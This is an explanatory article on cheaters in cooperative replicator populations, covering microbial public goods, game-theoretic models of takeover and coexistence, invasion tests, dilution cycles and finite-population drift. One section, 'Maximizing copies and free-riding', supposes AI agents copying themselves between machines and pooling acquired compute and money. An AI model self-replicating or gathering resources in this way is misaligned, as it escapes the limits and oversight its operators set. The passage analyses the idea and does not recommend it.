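# Cheaters in cooperative replicator populations: when free-riding variants take over and when they coexist with contributors

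## What cheaters are and what it means for one to spread

Bacteria need iron but often have trouble getting it, because in oxygenated water at neutral pH most iron is in forms that hardly dissolve. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that sometimes infects people, releases pyoverdine, a siderophore (an iron-gathering molecule) that binds iron and brings it into solution. A cell then takes in the iron-loaded molecule through a matching receptor on its surface (Kümmerli 2022, *Iron acquisition strategies in pseudomonads*). Any cell with that receptor can take in pyoverdine made by another cell. A mutant that makes no pyoverdine but still has the receptor can therefore get iron using its neighbours' pyoverdine, and it can outgrow them because it doesn't use resources to make its own.

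Biologists call such a mutant a cheater. They have found cheaters in bacteria, yeast and viruses, and among RNA molecules in the laboratory. *Equilibria and oscillations in cheat–cooperator dynamics* (Liu, Wild and West, 2023) collects experiments in which the cheaters disappeared or took over, experiments in which they settled at a steady share of the population, and others in which their share rose and fell in cycles.

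A replicator is anything that leaves copies which inherit its traits, such as an RNA molecule, a virus, a cell or a program. A public good is a product or resource that some members of a population make at some loss of fitness and that others can use. A cooperator, or contributor, is a variant that makes the good. A cheater, or free-rider, uses the good and contributes little or nothing to it. Cheating comes in degrees, so a cell that makes half as much pyoverdine as its neighbours is a cheater relative to them. It doesn't require intent, so a molecule can be a cheater. Ghoul, Griffin and West (2013), in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*, acknowledge the complaint that the word implies intent, but they keep it and define it formally.

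Write *f* for the cooperator fraction, the share of the population that are cooperators, so that the cheaters' share is 1 − *f*. What moves *f* is relative fitness, the growth of one variant divided by the growth of another in the same mixture. Suppose a flask starts the day with 9 million producers and 1 million non-producers, and ends it with 36 million and 8 million. The producers have multiplied by 4 and the non-producers by 8. The cheater's relative fitness is 2, and its share has gone from 10% to about 18%. Note that the producers have also grown, and still outnumber the cheaters by more than four to one. A relative fitness above 1 means that a variant's share is rising and nothing more. (Some biologists subtract logarithms instead of dividing, which puts the break-even point at 0.)

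A variant invades when it starts very rare and increases. It reaches fixation when it makes up the whole population. Whether invading cheaters reach fixation depends on whether their relative fitness, initially 2, stays above 1 as they multiply.

A cheater's relative fitness often is not constant. Under negative frequency dependence, it falls as cheaters make up more of the population. This may happen because a rare cheater is surrounded by producers, but more of its neighbours are cheaters as they become common. Under density dependence, relative fitness changes with the number of individuals present rather than their proportions. Liu and colleagues point out that a cheater in a crowded culture is on average closer to a producing cell and picks up more of what that cell releases. Replacing nine-tenths of a well-stirred culture with fresh medium cuts the density tenfold but leaves the cheaters'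 share, *f*, unchanged.

### Two questions in place of one

"Cheaters win" can mean that cheaters increase when they are rare in a population of cooperators, or that they still increase when they are common and only a few cooperators are left. An experiment that starts with 1% cheaters and runs for three days may show whether rare cheaters increase without showing whether cooperators eventually disappear.

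The easiest way to test what happens to cheaters once they are common is to track the few remaining cooperators, whose share must rise if the cheaters' share falls. An experimenter can therefore add a few cheaters to a flask of cooperators, add a few cooperators to a flask of cheaters, and see which newcomers increase. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes.

| Cheater's growth advantage when rare | Cheater's growth advantage when common | What happens |
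|---|---|---|
| + | + | The cheater goes to fixation (a prisoner's dilemma) |
| − | − | The cheater dies out |
| + | − | Both persist at a stable share (a snowdrift game) |
| − | + | The starting mix decides which one takes over |

The names in the table come from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, the cheater does better however common it is. In a snowdrift game, the rarer strategy does better, so neither can eliminate the other. Ecologists call the snowdrift outcome mutual invasibility, meaning that each variant can increase when rare.

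Freire, Gjini and Madec (2026), in *Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models*, set out the arithmetic for a well-mixed population. Let *A* be the cheater's growth advantage when cheaters are very rare, and *B* the cooperator's growth advantage when cooperators are very rare. In the simplest model the cheater's advantage follows a straight line, from *A* when there are hardly any cheaters to −*B* when there is hardly anything else. If *A* and *B* are both positive, the line crosses zero at

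*f* = *B* / (*A* + *B*).

With *A* = 0.3 and *B* = 0.1, the population settles at *f* = 0.25, or one contributor for every three cheaters, because cheaters grow faster above that fraction and contributors grow faster below it. If both numbers are negative, with *A* = −0.3 and *B* = −0.1, the line still crosses zero at *f* = 0.25, but each variant's relative growth rate now rises as it becomes more common. A population that starts with less than a quarter contributors therefore loses them all, and one that starts with more loses its cheaters.

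Contributors can coexist with cheaters and still be rare. If *A* is 0.99 and *B* is 0.01, the contributors persist at 1% of the population, but the signs in the table are the same as if they persisted at 99%. In a population of a hundred, 1% is a single individual, which can easily be lost by chance. Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation in Microbial Populations*, note that random fluctuations in a population's make-up shrink only with the square root of its size. A single new cheater may also die by chance before it divides, even if it has a real advantage.

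The test can also mislead in large populations. Measurements at the two ends of the range predict the outcome only if the advantage crosses zero at most once in between, and real growth curves can bend, so it may cross more than once. The outcome is even harder to predict with three or more variants. Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, recall that ecologists first treated invasion tests as a rule of thumb, and warn that in communities of many species, some may die out even if every species can grow when rare.

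Space can also affect the outcome. Cooperators may meet each other more often than they would by chance, which biologists call assortment, so more of the good reaches the variants that make it. Conditions may also differ from place to place. Freire and colleagues show that two variants can then coexist stably even if one of them cannot invade when rare, which the table rules out. Their result is mathematical and doesn't show how often real populations meet its conditions. But it means that a failed invasion is weaker evidence against coexistence in a patchy habitat than in a stirred flask.

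### When numbers change as well as shares

The table shows proportions but omits population size, which doesn't matter in a vessel that holds that size constant. But many populations repeatedly grow and crash, and in these the proportions may never settle, or the whole population may die out.

In Liu and colleagues' model, neither frequency dependence nor density dependence makes the cheaters' share oscillate in an undisturbed population. Regular bottlenecks (sudden cuts in population size, as when an experimenter dilutes a culture) can cause cycles if the cheaters' advantage depends on density. Just after each cut, the population is sparse, cheaters gain little from the cooperators, and the cooperators' share rises. As the population fills up again, the advantage returns to the cheaters. A single pair of signs can't describe such a population, because the signs depend on when they are measured.

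A population that needs the good to survive risks collapse if a cheater reaches fixation, because no contributors remain to produce the good. The cheater's relative fitness can stay above 1 throughout the decline, since it is a ratio and both variants can shrink together. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024), in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, study the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When food runs out, its cells gather and some become spores. They report that in earlier laboratory experiments, cheaters of this species spread quickly and sometimes caused large population crashes and even extinctions.

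### When a non-producer counts as a cheater

It is easier to find a variant that makes none of a public good than to show that it cheats. A bacterium that doesn't make the siderophore pyoverdine may get its iron another way. Kümmerli describes *Pseudomonas* cells that import dissolved iron directly or take up siderophores released by other species. A non-producer that lives on dissolved iron is not exploiting other cells.

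*The evolution of cheating in viruses* (Leeks, West and Ghoul, 2021) gives three criteria for identifying a cheater. The suspected cheater must do worse than the cooperator when each is grown alone, but better when they are grown together. The cooperator must also do worse in the mixture than it does alone.

A cheater must grow poorly on its own. This requirement excludes a variant that simply grows better than the contributors, which may well drive them extinct but does not depend on them. Comparing a variant's growth alone with its growth alongside contributors can also show where the benefit comes from. For example, a virus genome may lack the gene for replicase, the enzyme that copies the genome. If it makes no copies in a cell by itself but many in a cell it shares with an intact genome, it must be using the intact genome's replicase.

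Some definitions of cheating don't require harm to the cooperator. Schaal and colleagues call a strain a defector if it makes far fewer spores than normal by itself, and a cheater if it also exploits a partner well enough to outcompete it in a mixture, even if the partner makes no fewer spores than it would alone. This looser definition is enough for predicting which variant spreads, because a variant's share of the population rises or falls with its relative fitness. Harm to the cooperator matters for whether the population will persist.

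On either definition, whether a variant cheats depends on its partner and the conditions. *The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* found that *P. aeruginosa* mutants that don't make pyoverdine outcompeted the strain they came from but lost to a producer from a different strain, probably because each strain's receptor fits its own version of the molecule. Schaal and colleagues found that the cheaters' advantage generally shrank or vanished if either party had previously grown on poor food. Many suspected cheaters have never been properly tested. In mutualisms, partnerships between species such as figs and fig wasps, *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) found many low-quality partners but very little fitness data showing that any of them cheat.

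Biologists also disagree about whether cheaters must descend from cooperators. Some say they must, which excludes cuckoos and perhaps the satellite viruses that live off other viruses. Leeks and colleagues prefer a broader definition that doesn't require this ancestry. The broader definition seems better for predicting what happens to a population, since cheaters that take the same amount from a cooperator harm it equally, whatever their ancestry.

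### Maximizing copies and free-riding

The same questions arise for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with some independence. Suppose such agents could copy themselves from machine to machine, and copies from one lineage pooled the computing time, money and working methods they acquired. A variant tuned only to copy itself might use the pool without adding to it. It might then crowd out the contributors and fail along with them, or it might settle at some share of the population. No self-sustaining, evolving population of AI agents has been documented, so any answer is an inference from models and from analogues such as bacteria and viruses.

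A replicator that copies itself as much as it can does not necessarily free-ride. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, and it has produced many cooperators. Leeks and colleagues give two broad reasons: contributing can bring a net benefit to the contributor, or it can help others that carry the same cooperative gene.

In their simplest example of a public good, a group multiplies every unit that a member contributes by *M* and divides the result equally among its *N* members, so the contributor gets back *M*/*N*. If *M* is 3, each unit contributed in a pool of two agents returns 1.5 to the contributor. A variant whose only goal is to maximize its own copies should therefore contribute, even though its partner gains more from the contribution than it does. In a pool of ten, the return is 0.3, and the same variant should contribute nothing unless the other nine are copies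 of itself, in which case the full 3 units go to making more of the same program. Whether the variant should contribute thus depends on the size and membership of the pool, even though its goal stays the same.

Free-riding also does not imply skill at copying. An agent with a broken contribution routine might draw on the pool and still copy itself more slowly than contributors do, in which case its lineage would dwindle.

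We can apply the biologists' comparison here by running the variant without contributors. If its copying slows or stops, it depended on the pool and is a free-rider, but if it copies as fast as before, it is a rival. Contributors could stop a free-rider by closing the pool to it, but this would not affect a rival.

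## When theory predicts takeover and when it predicts coexistence

Suppose a population stays the same size and only the proportions of cheaters and cooperators change, as in a vessel that loses one cell for every cell that divides. Whether cheaters take over then depends largely on how much each additional unit of the public good increases growth. It also depends on the private share *e*, the fraction of the good that its producer keeps before the rest becomes available to all, and on *c*, the growth that a cooperator gives up to make the good. Both are on a scale where the full benefit is 1.

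### From payoffs to shares

Write P_C for the payoff of a cooperator and P_D for that of a cheater (D is for "defector", the game theorists' word). A payoff here is a growth rate. A variant's share rises when its payoff is above the population's average, which is *f*P_C + (1 − *f*)P_D. Subtracting that average from P_C gives the replicator equation, in the form used by Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*:

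d*f*/d*t* = *f*(1 − *f*)(P_C − P_D).

The factor *f*(1 − *f*) is largest in an even mix and zero when one variant is alone, so it affects only how fast the shares change. The direction of change depends on the sign of P_C − P_D. The two invasion tests measure that sign near *f* = 1, where cheaters are rare, and near *f* = 0, where cooperators are rare.

The equation takes the payoffs as given. Cremer and colleagues stress that it provides no basis for choosing them, so the biological reasons for that choice have to come from outside the equation.

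### Constant returns

Let each contributor make one unit of the good, keep *e* of it, and release the rest into a pool from which everyone draws equally. Everyone then gets *f*(1 − *e*) from the pool. If growth is proportional to the amount of good an individual has, the payoffs are

P_D = *f*(1 − *e*)

P_C = *e* + *f*(1 − *e*) − *c*.

Contributors and cheaters gain the same amount from the pool, so the difference between them is *e* − *c* whatever *f* is, and no stable mixture is possible. Contributors take over if the benefit they keep, *e*, is greater than what they lose by contributing, *c*, and cheaters take over if it is smaller. If *e* and *c* are equal, selection favours neither and the shares drift by chance.

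With *e* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.3, for example, contributors grow more slowly than cheaters by 0.1 whether they are 99% of the population or 1%. As contributors disappear, the population's growth rate falls from 0.7 when all are contributors to 0 when all are cheaters. The shrinking pool slows both variants equally, so this decline doesn't help the contributors.

Free-riding seems hardest to overcome when the public good is linear, and biologists may assume linearity too readily. *The Limits of Our Explanation* notes that researchers frequently treat group hunting by *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells release enzymes that digest their prey, as a linear public good. It suggests that a nonlinear or threshold good may describe the hunting better.

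A nonlinear good can also behave almost like a linear one. Patel, Raymond and colleagues (2019) point out in *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria* that a cheater's advantage barely depends on its frequency when selection is weak. A cheater that makes 99% as much as its neighbours hardly changes the total supply even when it becomes common, so the conditions that first favoured it persist.

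### Diminishing returns

A starving cell gains a lot from a little sugar, while a well-fed cell gains hardly anything from the same amount. One way to express this is to raise the amount of good to a power *a* below 1, as Gore and colleagues did in 2009 to describe yeast that share digested sugar:

P_D = [*f*(1 − *e*)]ᵃ

P_C = [*e* + *f*(1 − *e*)]ᵃ − *c*.

The pool no longer cancels out when comparing contributors with free-riders, because the contributor's private share adds to what the pool supplies and is worth less when the pool is full.

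Consider a few cheaters among contributors, with *f* close to 1. A contributor's payoff is 1 − *c* and a cheater's is (1 − *e*)ᵃ, so cheaters invade if

*c* > 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵃ.

Next consider a few contributors among cheaters, with *f* close to 0. The pool is empty, so cheaters get nothing and a contributor gets *e*ᵃ − *c*. Contributors invade if

*c* < *e*ᵃ.

When *a* is below 1, *e*ᵃ + (1 − *e*)ᵃ is greater than 1, so a range of costs always satisfies both conditions. Within that range, each variant can invade the other, and the two coexist.

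The case *a* = 1/2, where growth rises with the square root of the good, has a simple solution. Setting the payoffs equal gives √(*e* + *x*) − √*x* = *c*, where *x* = *f*(1 − *e*) is what the pool supplies. Moving √*x* to the right and squaring both sides gives √*x* = (*e*/*c* − *c*)/2, and therefore

*f*\* = (*e*/*c* − *c*)² / (4(1 − *e*)).

Take *e* = 0.2. Contributors fix if *c* is below about 0.106. They settle at 44% of the population for *c* = 0.15, at 20% for *c* = 0.2 and at 4% for *c* = 0.3, and they vanish if *c* is above about 0.447. (These figures are arithmetic on the formula, with values of *e* and *c* picked for illustration. Nobody measured them.)

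The pattern arises because the private share raises a contributor's growth less as contributors become more common. For a contributor alone among cheaters, a private share of 0.2 units of good raises growth by √0.2, or 0.447. When a fifth of the population contributes, the pool already supplies 0.16 units, and the private share raises growth from 0.4 to 0.6. When everyone contributes, it raises growth by only 0.106. Contributors become more common as long as the private share raises their growth by more than contributing reduces it.

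Most of that fall happens while contributors are still rare, so estimates of the mixture from invasion tests can be far off. With *e* = *c* = 0.2, the cheater's advantage when rare is 0.094 and the cooperator's is 0.247. These values correctly imply that both variants persist, but the straight-line formula *B*/(*A* + *B*) predicts an equilibrium of 72% contributors when the true figure is 20%.

Coexistence keeps the contributors from going extinct, but the population still misses most of the benefit they could provide. At equilibrium, both variants grow at 0.4, half the rate of a population made up entirely of contributors.

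Contributors do much better when they keep a larger share of what they make. If the cost *c* stays at 0.2, they need to keep more than 4% to persist and more than 36% to exclude cheaters. Cremer and colleagues report that yeast cells lose about 99% of the sugar they digest to their neighbours. If contributors keep the other 1% (*e* = 0.01) and the square-root curve is the same, they would persist up to *c* = 0.1, but at *c* = 0.05 they would make up only about 0.6% of the population.

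The square root is only one possible curve. Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, use a different one for groups of *N* members who split the good equally. The first contributor adds *b* to the group's benefit, and each further contributor adds *δ* times as much as the one before. The first contributor thus gets back *b*/*N* from its own contribution, and the last gets back *bδ*ᴺ⁻¹/*N*. If *δ* is below 1, the first return is the larger. When the cost lies between the two, it pays to contribute among cheaters and to cheat among contributors, so they coexist at

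*f*\* = [1 − (*Nc*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1))] / (1 − *δ*).

In groups of five with *δ* = 0.8 and *b* equal to eight times the cost of contributing, the first contributor gets back 1.6 times that cost and the fifth gets back about 0.66 times. The formula gives an equilibrium of 55% contributors. A contributor's private share in this model is its portion of an equal split, so coexistence doesn't require contributors to have privileged access to the good.

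### When the good also comes from outside

Populations often get some of the good for free. There may be a little dissolved iron in the water, or an experimenter may add glucose to yeast that would otherwise have to digest sucrose. Let *g* be this outside supply, available to everyone, and add it to both brackets:

P_D = [*g* + *f*(1 − *e*)]ᵃ

P_C = [*g* + *e* + *f*(1 − *e*)]ᵃ − *c*.

For *a* = 1/2 the algebra is the same as before, except that *x* now stands for the pool and the outside supply together. The equilibrium becomes

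*f*\* = [(*e*/*c* − *c*)²/4 − *g*] / (1 − *e*).

With *e* = *c* = 0.2, contributors make up 20% of the population when *g* is zero, 10% when *g* is 0.08, and none of it when *g* reaches 0.16.

At first, this outside supply doesn't increase growth, because each unit replaces one that contributors would have made. A cheater at equilibrium still has 0.16 units of the good, and the population still grows at 0.4. Growth starts to rise only when *g* passes 0.16. By then the contributors are gone, so none of the good would be made if the outside supply later stopped.

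A good that lasts can have much the same effect, because today's cheaters can still use what earlier contributors made. *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics* models the stock of the good separately from the number of contributors. In its snowdrift example, contributors do better than cheaters when the stock is below 0.5 and worse when it is above. If the good decays half as fast, half as many contributors can keep the stock at that level.

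This result requires diminishing returns. With constant returns, *g* cancels out. With accelerating returns, *g* helps contributors because it moves both types to a steeper part of the curve.

### Accelerating returns and thresholds

If *a* is above 1, each further unit of the good adds more to growth than the last. The two invasion conditions are the same as before, but now *e*ᵃ is smaller than 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵃ. For costs between those values, the system is bistable, meaning that neither variant can invade the other and the starting mix determines which one takes over.

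With *a* = 2, the payoffs are equal at *f* = (*c* − *e*²)/(2*e*(1 − *e*)). For *e* = *c* = 0.2, this tipping point is 50%. The table compares the three kinds of return for *e* = 0.2.

| Cost *c* | Diminishing (*a* = 1/2) | Constant (*a* = 1) | Accelerating (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Contributors take over | Contributors take over | Contributors need to start above 3% |
| 0.15 | Stable at 44% contributors | Contributors take over | Contributors need to start above 34% |
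| 0.2 | Stable at 20% | No selection | Contributors need to start above 50% |
| 0.3 | Stable at 4% | Cheaters take over | Contributors need to start above 81% |
| 0.5 | Cheaters take over | Cheaters take over | Cheaters take over |

Some goods have accelerating returns at first and diminishing returns later. *Bacillus thuringiensis*, the bacterium that Patel and colleagues study, makes a toxin that perforates the guts of insects that swallow its spores. Too little toxin leaves the gut intact, and once the gut has holes, more toxin is useless. Cheaters that make no toxin can enter through the same holes.

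Patel and colleagues describe this as a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone in a group benefits once enough members contribute. In the simplest version, one volunteer is enough. A contributor always gets 1 − *c*. A cheater gets 1 unless all the other *N* − 1 members also cheat, in which case it gets nothing. The expected payoffs are equal when the probability that all the others cheat, (1 − *f*)ᴺ⁻¹, equals *c*.

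With *c* = 0.2, the population settles at 80% contributors in groups of two, 33% in groups of five and 16% in groups of ten. The chance that a group contains no volunteer rises from 4% to 13% to 17%, even though larger groups have more potential volunteers. Larger groups do better with some threshold goods. Patel and colleagues also model cells that can evolve any level of toxin production, and in that model larger groups make more toxin in total and infect more often.

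Requiring two volunteers changes the outcome again, because a single contributor among cheaters now produces no benefit. In groups of five with *c* = 0.2, a member gains by contributing only if exactly one of the other four contributes. Contributors therefore increase only when the chance of that exceeds 0.2, which requires *f* to be between about 6% and 55%. They disappear if they start below 6% and settle at 55% if they start above it. An experimenter who ran only the two invasion tests would see rare cheaters increase among contributors and rare contributors fail among cheaters, and would wrongly conclude that cheaters always take over.

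Invasion tests can also wrongly suggest that cheaters will die out. Llabrés and colleagues consider populations whose members interact sometimes in pairs and sometimes in threes, with diminishing returns in one and accelerating returns in the other. Suppose that nine interactions in ten are in pairs, where the second contribution adds half as much as the first, and the rest are in threes, where each contribution adds three times as much as the one before. If the first contribution brings a benefit of 2.1 times its cost, their equations give a stable mixture at 9% contributors and a tipping point at 60%. Contributors can invade a population of cheaters, but cheaters can't invade a population of contributors, so both tests suggest that the cheaters will die out. Yet if contributors start below 60%, the population settles at the 9% mixture and the cheaters persist.

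### Partial contributors and assortment

The models so far have only two variants, one that contributes fully and one that contributes nothing. Sasaki and Okada find that if contributions can evolve in small steps, a stable mixture of the two extremes may not last.

Suppose players interact in pairs, and one full contribution brings each player a benefit of 3, while a second adds only 1 more for each. A full contribution costs the giver 2 and a half contribution costs 0.75. If players can only contribute fully or not at all, the population settles at half contributors and half cheaters, with an average payoff of 1.5. If small mutations can produce intermediate contributions, the two types' contributions converge in Sasaki and Okada's equations until everyone contributes half. The average payoff is then 2.25, because the total contribution is unchanged but two half contributions cost less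 than one full one.

This merging always occurs in their snowdrift model if costs accelerate, meaning that each additional unit of contribution costs more than the last. If costs decelerate strongly enough, a uniform population instead splits into high and low contributors. Stable coexistence between two variants therefore doesn't guarantee that both will persist over long-term evolution. The outcome depends partly on whether mutations can reduce production slightly or can only eliminate it.

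Contributors do better in most of these models if they meet each other more often than by chance (assortment). Suppose the fraction of contributors around a contributor is *r* + (1 − *r*)*f*, and around a cheater only (1 − *r*)*f*. Putting this into the payoffs has the same effect as raising the private share from *e* to *e* + *r*(1 − *e*), since some of what a contributor gives away now reaches other contributors. With *a* = 1/2 and *e* = *c* = 0.2, an *r* of 0.1 raises the equilibrium from 20% contributors to 50%. With constant returns, assortment can change the outcome from cheaters taking over to contributors taking over. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, assume weak selection and a particular rule for who copies whom. They calculate that in well-mixed groups of three, a linear good must return three times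 what is put in before selection favours contributing, but only twice if each individual belongs to just two fixed groups. Threshold goods can be an exception. In Patel and colleagues' model with ten spores to a host, moderate clustering sometimes helped cheaters, because groups rich in contributors made more toxin than they needed and the few cheaters among them benefited without making any.

### Cheaters that vanish abruptly

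In the square-root model, the mixture changes smoothly as costs change, but in other models it changes abruptly. Feigel and Morozov (2026), in *To clean or not to clean*, describe people who use the same equipment one after another, as in a gym. An infected user contaminates the equipment, and the next user may catch the infection. Some people clean after use, which protects others, and some clean before use, which protects only themselves. Some do both, and cheaters never clean. Feigel and Morozov suggest that the model could also apply to shared digital storage that can carry malware.

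The shares of these four strategies follow a replicator equation with an added term for social pressure, which pushes the population towards fewer infections. Feigel and Morozov express the costs of cleaning and of infection relative to the strength of that pressure. They set the cost of cleaning at 6, started with 70% cheaters, and repeated the calculation with increasing costs of infection. Cheaters persisted up to an infection cost of about 9.8, above which their share dropped straight to zero.

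Once the cheaters have gone, they may not return even if costs go back to values at which a mixture would also be stable. To invade a population in which everyone cleans after use, cheaters have to exceed a critical share, roughly 4% when the cost of cleaning is 6. This threshold depends on the cost of cleaning but not on the cost of infection, because people who clean only after use run the same risk of infection as people who never clean. Lowering the cost of cleaning therefore helps protect such a population from cheaters, but raising the cost of infection does not.

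The model's result depends largely on social pressure. A cheater faces the same infection risk as someone who cleans only after use, but doesn't have to clean, so its payoff is always higher. Without the social pressure term, cheaters would outcompete those who clean only after use, however harmful infection was. The model may suit people who see signs and hear complaints, and Feigel and Morozov find broad agreement with a study of a university gym. But bacteria have no obvious counterpart to a force that pushes everyone towards the common interest.

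### How long chance takes to end a mixture

The replicator equation assumes an effectively infinite population. In a finite population with no new mutations or migrants, chance eventually removes one of the variants, even from a stable mixture, so the practical question is how long this takes.

In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring study a population of fixed size *N*. At each step, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random individual. One generation is roughly *N* steps. They calculate how long a single mutant takes to spread to the whole population, counting only the cases in which it succeeds.

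If the variants are equally fit, takeover takes *N* − 1 generations in a population of *N*, or about a million generations in a population of a million. If one variant is always fitter, the time grows only with the logarithm of *N*. The formula for this case gives about 290 generations for a cheater that is always 10% fitter to take over the same population when it succeeds, but a cheater that starts from a single copy succeeds only about 9% of the time.

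With a stable mixture, the time until one variant is lost grows exponentially with the population size *N*. Selection pushes the variants' shares back toward the mixture whenever they drift away, so losing a variant takes a long run of chance births and deaths that go against selection, and that run must be longer in a larger population. Antal and Scheuring conclude that in large populations the two variants coexist for practical purposes.

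The population size needed for lasting coexistence depends on how rare the rarer variant is. Their method also works for the square-root good, if births are proportional to payoffs. With *e* = *c* = 0.2 and 20% contributors at equilibrium, each extra hundred individuals multiplies the expected time before one variant is lost by chance by roughly 300. With *c* = 0.3 and 4% contributors, each extra hundred multiplies it by only about five. A population of a hundred then has only about four contributors, but in a flask of many millions of cells, even 4% is safe from chance loss. If individuals can also grow without the good, selection is weaker and chance loss happens sooner.

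The exponential rule has exceptions, mostly in small or structured populations. *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012) gives an example with 30 individuals, where takeover would take 870 steps, or 29 generations, if the variants were equally fit. For some payoffs that allow coexistence, moderate selection shortened this time, and only strong selection made it very long. *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (2017) studies a ring where each individual interacts only with its two neighbours, and finds payoffs for which the time grows with the cube of *N*, far slower than exponential growth. In *The Impact of Time Delay on Mutant Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2024), a long enough delay in a snowdrift game made takeover quicker than no delay did.

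All these waiting times are for a constant *N*. A population of millions that occasionally shrinks to a few dozen can lose its contributors while it is small, even if they would have lasted a long time at full size.

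## Theory with changing population size: cycles, bottlenecks and collapse

The number of microbes in a laboratory flask is rarely constant. They grow until the food runs low, and then the experimenter moves a small sample into fresh medium, where they grow again. The cheaters' share may depend on how crowded the flask is, and if growth depends on the public good, the number of cells also depends on how many cheaters there are.

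### One cycle of growth and dilution

Liu and colleagues begin with logistic growth, in which a sparse population grows exponentially and then slows to a halt at a carrying capacity *K*, the density that the food can support. Write N_C for the density of cooperators and N_D for that of cheaters:

dN_C/d*t* = *r* N_C [1 − (N_C + N_D)/*K*]

dN_D/d*t* = *h u v r* N_D [1 − (N_C + N_D)/*K*].

Here *r* is the growth rate of cooperators in a nearly empty flask, and *h* is how many times faster cheaters grow when they can exploit cooperators fully. The factors *u* and *v*, both between 0 and 1, reduce the cheaters' growth when exploitation is harder. The factor *u* rises with the density of cooperators (density dependence), and *v* rises with their proportion, *f* (frequency dependence). Cheaters grow faster than cooperators whenever *huv* is above 1.

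Without dilution, every version of this model ends in a fixed mixture, because both growth rates fall to zero at the carrying capacity. Liu and colleagues count this as coexistence, but the final mixture can depend on the starting one. Suppose *K* is 10, *h* is 2, *v* is always 1, and *u* jumps from 0 to 1 when the cooperators' density reaches 2. A population that starts at a density of 1 with 10% cheaters ends with 17% cheaters, and one that starts at the same density with 50% ends with 42%. Nothing would bring the population back to either final share after a disturbance.

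Diluting the culture tenfold each time it fills up restarts growth, and the same example then settles into a repeating cycle. A full flask has a density of 6.3 cooperators and 3.7 cheaters. Dilution leaves 0.63 and 0.37, still 37% cheaters. The cheaters can't grow until the cooperators reach a density of 2, and by then the cheaters' share has fallen to 16%. From that point they grow twice as fast as the cooperators, and their share is back at 37% when the food runs out. Over the whole cycle both variants have multiplied by ten, which exactly makes up for the dilution. (The values of *h* and of the threshold are illustrative.)

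Frequency dependence alone doesn't produce this cycle, because dilution leaves the proportions unchanged. If *u* is always 1 and only *v* varies, the shares move towards the value of *f* at which *hv* equals 1 and stay there. Dilution only allows the extra growth needed to reach that value.

Liu and colleagues ran their model with every combination of weak and strong density and frequency dependence. Stronger density dependence made the swings larger. Frequency dependence enlarged them when density dependence was weak and reduced them when density dependence was close to full strength. A larger *h* narrowed the range of conditions that produced cycles, because cheaters could spread even in a sparse population.

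In the example above, diluting the culture twofold instead of tenfold narrows the swing in the cheaters' share to between 64% and 72%. Diluting it more than 25-fold eliminates the cheaters, because they can multiply at most 25-fold between starting to grow and running out of food.

These swings are easy to miss because they repeat in the same way after every dilution. An experimenter who samples the flask only when it is full will always find 37% cheaters and may conclude that the mixture is steady.

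### Slower cycles

Experiments with RNA molecules have shown cycles that span many rounds of dilution. Liu and colleagues reproduced such slower cycles by adding chance. They simulated a population split into many groups. After each round of growth, the simulation pooled two randomly chosen groups and drew small samples from the pool to start two new groups. It counted whole individuals, so a new group could by chance start with unusually many cheaters or with none.

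With strong density dependence, the cheaters' share of the whole population rose and fell roughly every 10 to 20 rounds. These swings were smaller with more groups or larger groups, as expected if chance drove them. Liu and colleagues suggest that cheaters do well in some groups and badly in others, and that limited mixing delays the approach to a steady share. More mixing generally made the swings less regular, which supports this explanation.

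Cheaters may increase the differences between groups. In the model of *Plasticity facilitates sustainable growth in the commons*, the spread of cheaters depletes the good and lowers population density. Groups then vary more in composition, with some made up mostly of producers and others mostly of cheaters.

Some models produce cycles without any dilution. Brown and Taddei (2007), in *The Durability of Public Goods*, find oscillations in snowdrift games when the public good persists. Its supply then depends on the past number of cooperators, so the advantage shifts between the variants only after a delay.

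Changes in group size can also produce cycles. A contributor to an equally shared pool gets back *M*/*N* per unit, the multiplier divided by the group size. If cheaters thin the population, groups become smaller, and once *N* is below *M*, a contributor gets back more than it puts in. Contributors then recover, the population grows, groups become larger, and cheating is favored again. Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli found that this feedback can give lasting cycles, but only for a very narrow range of *M*. Within that range the swings quickly become larger, and beyond it the population dies out. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that cycles require bottlenecks therefore holds for their model and others like it, but other kinds of feedback can produce cycles without bottlenecks imposed by an experimenter.

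### When growth depends entirely on the good

In Liu and colleagues' model, cheaters can't destroy the population. They compete with cooperators for food, but a cooperator in a nearly empty flask grows at the rate *r* even if all its neighbours are cheaters. In *Tragedy of the Commons in the Chemostat*, Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2018) study the opposite case, in which neither type can grow without the public good.

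A chemostat is a vessel into which fresh medium flows at the same rate as culture flows out. In this one, the medium contains a nutrient that cells can't use until an enzyme digests it. Cooperators release the enzyme, and the digested nutrient is equally available to every cell. Both variants take it up at the same rate, but cooperators put only a fraction *q* of it into growth and use the rest to make enzyme.

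Let *G* be the growth rate that the digested nutrient allows a cheater, and *w* the rate at which the outflow removes cells. Cheaters then increase at the rate *G* − *w* and cooperators at *qG* − *w*. Because the outflow removes both variants equally, the ratio of cooperators to cheaters falls at the rate (1 − *q*)*G* as long as any digested nutrient remains. With *q* = 0.8, the ratio falls by about 13% in the time cheaters take to divide once, and by three-quarters over ten divisions.

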